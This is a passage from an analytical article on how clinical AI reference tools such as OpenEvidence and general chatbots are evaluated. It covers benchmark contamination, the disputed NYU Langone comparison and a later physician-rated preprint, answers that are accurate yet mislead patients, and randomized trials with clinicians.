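This score is weak evidence of whether Darwin is better than its competitors. GPT-5 had already answered 95.6% of MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, which leaves 56 wrong answers out of 1,273. Two systems at 96% and 97% differ by about 13 questions, and random variation in which questions the exam includes could produce a gap that size. If the answer key contains mistakes, a model can reach 100% only by giving the same wrong answers. The questions have also been public for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

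OpenEvidence itself had raised a similar objection a few months earlier, after it lost a comparison that used MedQA and another public test. It criticized the use of those tests, citing data contamination as one reason.

Even a clean exam would measure only part of what clinicians need, because it doesn't score whether an answer is complete or whether its citation supports it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained physicians on nephrology board exams, but that trials of whether such models help clinicians diagnose correctly have had mixed results.

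### The dispute over general and specialized tools

On June 12, 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison of two specialized tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The general models did better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the study and the argument that followed.

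The NYU team began with 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models had been exposed to the benchmark answers in training, which would bias the result in their favor. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

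OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, objecting to the contaminated benchmarks and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce the study, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their rating rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set.

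Oermann replied that the team stands by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution and the journal require, and declined to comment further. Spichak notes that the team first submitted the paper on December 1, 2025. That date could help test OpenEvidence's allegation only if compared with the date of its refusal, which the article does not give.

The contamination objection is sound for the 500 benchmark questions but much weaker for the 100 physician queries, which the team added in response to it. UpToDate's objection applies mainly to those 100 queries. Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, researchers outside the study, found the physician ratings its most convincing part. Ghassemi also thought holistic ratings would favor general models because those models write more fluently.

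A later preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result. Physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system had written them. The main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. Across all three general models, OpenEvidence's average win difference was 24.7 points on accuracy and higher on the other four criteria.

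The table compares the physician-rated parts of the two studies. Some of the NYU details come from the preprint's account of that study.

| | NYU Langone study | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, from a hospital version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Rating | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
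| Raters matched to questions by specialty | Not known | Yes |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from the winning side's own users. Clinicians may send different kinds of questions to ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, and each company has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. In the preprint, physicians also rated answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 14.1 points on those questions, compared with 24.7 on its own users' questions. An advantage on familiar questions could therefore explain part of its lead, but probably not all of it, although the HealthBench figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3 to 25 points).

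OpenEvidence also helped plan the preprint's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians who responded. None of the preprint's authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician specified the analysis in advance and did not know which system was which. But one author, Anupam Jena, was also the corresponding author of the *JAMA* usage study, which three OpenEvidence employees co-authored.

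The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey, so the raters could differ from other physicians in many ways. Just over half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, but this alone does not explain OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy, which was still 22.6 points among physicians without an account, compared with 33.8 among those with one.

The ratings are fairly noisy. Raters took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five measures. The kappa for agreement between raters was 0.23 to 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on how easy an answer is to verify. In the main analysis, raters saw the answers without citations, so they could judge source quality only from what the text mentioned. OpenEvidence still had its largest lead on source quality, at 38.8 points, and some of that lead may reflect a general impression of the answer. When physicians saw the citations,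 the lead grew to 59.3 points, which suggests that the sources also affected their ratings.

Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 came last on every measure, but it wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, it was about even on accuracy. OpenEvidence led whether its answer was longer or shorter.

The preprint is larger, and anyone can inspect its questions, answers and ratings. The NYU study was independent of the companies it tested, apart from the disputed conflict of interest. Neither provides strong enough evidence for a hospital to determine which kind of tool is more accurate. Some clinicians use both kinds of tool. Rodman, who directs AI programs at a research and education center, told Spichak that he looks up simple evidence, such as a drug dose, in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. The Wisconsin dosing error is a reason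 to check the dose elsewhere too.

### Why the dispute says little about retrieval

The preprint switched on web search for all three general models, so it compared one way of searching with another. The preprint and the NYU result are therefore not opposing evidence on whether retrieval helps.

The products also differ in more than their search. As a rough model, the difference in ratings between a specialized tool $s$ and a general one $g$ is

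$$D=(M_s-M_g)+(R_s-R_g)+(P_s-P_g)$$

where $M$ is what the underlying language model contributes, $R$ what retrieval and any checking modules contribute, and $P$ what the presentation contributes, including length, layout and tone. Each study measures only $D$. A lead of 25 points could come entirely from better retrieval. It could also come from retrieval that is 5 points worse and presentation that is 30 points better.

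To separate these, researchers would need to know which model OpenEvidence uses and run that model with and without the company's search, keeping the answers in the same format. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary system, and their descriptions of it differ. Lotan and colleagues call OpenEvidence a retrieval-augmented tool, while Spichak calls it a language model trained on medical literature. If its advantage comes from training, a hospital that copied its retrieval would not get the same benefit.

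The tools also change without notice. The preprint identifies the tested system only by date, June 15, 2026, because OpenEvidence gave no version number. OpenEvidence released new models less than three months later, so the results may describe a product that clinicians no longer use.

The preprint is therefore weak support for the claim that medicine needs specialized modules. It suggests that engineering a system for a particular group of users can produce answers they prefer to those of a strong general model with web search. It does not show which part of the engineering was responsible, or whether OpenEvidence has anything like the filters and claim checks that researchers have tested.

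### Accurate answers that mislead patients

*Position*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an answer can be dangerous for patients even if every module works, so that each sentence is true and supported by its citation. It examined how real systems answered many realistic patient queries on topics such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures. It reports that the systems take facts out of context, leave out important sources, and reinforce misconceptions in the question.

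For example, a patient nervous about a new prescription might type "dangers of apixaban". The search would return passages about bleeding, because those match the words. The answer might list the bleeding risks accurately, with a good citation for each. But if it doesn't mention that stopping the drug raises the risk of a stroke, the patient could reasonably decide to stop taking it. A doctor would probably first ask why the patient was worried.

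Most of the modules in this literature would not prevent this. A relevance filter would keep the bleeding passages, and a claim check would pass every sentence. Rewriting the query could help, but only if the module detected that the question was one-sided and also searched for the benefits of treatment. *Position* recommends systems that better account for how a reader will interpret an answer and that better understand their source documents. It also suggests changing how systems display answers.

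*Position* argues that patients may come away from a generated answer with a very different understanding than from the original source. This in effect answers the objection that search engines have always returned one-sided pages for one-sided queries. A page about apixaban's side effects usually also includes what the drug is for and a warning that patients should not stop taking it on their own, and a summary can omit both. The argument is plausible, but the paper's evidence is about the quality of the answers. Showing that patients are misled more often would require an experiment in which some read the answer, others read the source, and both groups then say what they would do.

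Clinicians have more background knowledge they can use to correct a one-sided answer, though perhaps not much more when the question is outside their specialty. The irrelevant miscarriage research in the Wisconsin report is a similar failure in a tool for professionals.

### Trials with clinicians

A tool can give good answers without improving decisions, because doctors may ignore a correct answer or follow a wrong one. Randomized trials measure the combined effect of the tool's answers and how doctors use them. The best-known trials tested GPT-4 as a chatbot rather than a retrieval tool, so they are only indirect evidence about retrieval tools.

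In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8), and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though it did much better than they did on these cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have prompted it poorly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

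A different trial had a better result for treatment decisions, the kind of question that physicians most often send to OpenEvidence. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 physicians assessed five patient-management cases, and that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with access also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain could come from the extra time rather than the advice. The cases were also written vignettes, in which someone had already selected the relevant facts about the patient.

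If doctors dismiss correct answers, raising a tool's accuracy from 92% to 95% will hardly change their decisions. A module that shows the doctor why the answer is right, for example by quoting the matching sentence from a guideline, might help more than one that slightly improves accuracy, though neither trial tested this.

A trial of OpenEvidence with medical residents began in October 2025, according to Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations. When the entry was last updated, in February 2026, the researchers expected to finish collecting the main data by the end of April, so the trial is either under way or recently finished. One of its main outcomes is how clinically appropriate the residents' decisions are when they use the tool's output, scored on a ten-point scale. This is closer to real use than an exam, but it still measures decisions rather than patients' health.

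Trials can also compare whole approaches to care. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) randomized complex heart cases to usual care or to care assisted by AMIE, Google's experimental medical system. AMIE is not a tool clinicians already use, but a similar trial could test one.

Measuring an effect on patients' health would take a much larger trial, because a reference tool changes only some decisions. Suppose 10% of patients have a complication under usual care. If the tool changes the decision for one patient in ten and halves the risk for those patients, the overall rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomized whole clinics. Most research teams could not run a trial that large,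 but a company with 700,000 clinicians using its product each month perhaps could. It could give a new retrieval or verification module to a random half of willing hospitals first and compare their patients' records with those of the other half.
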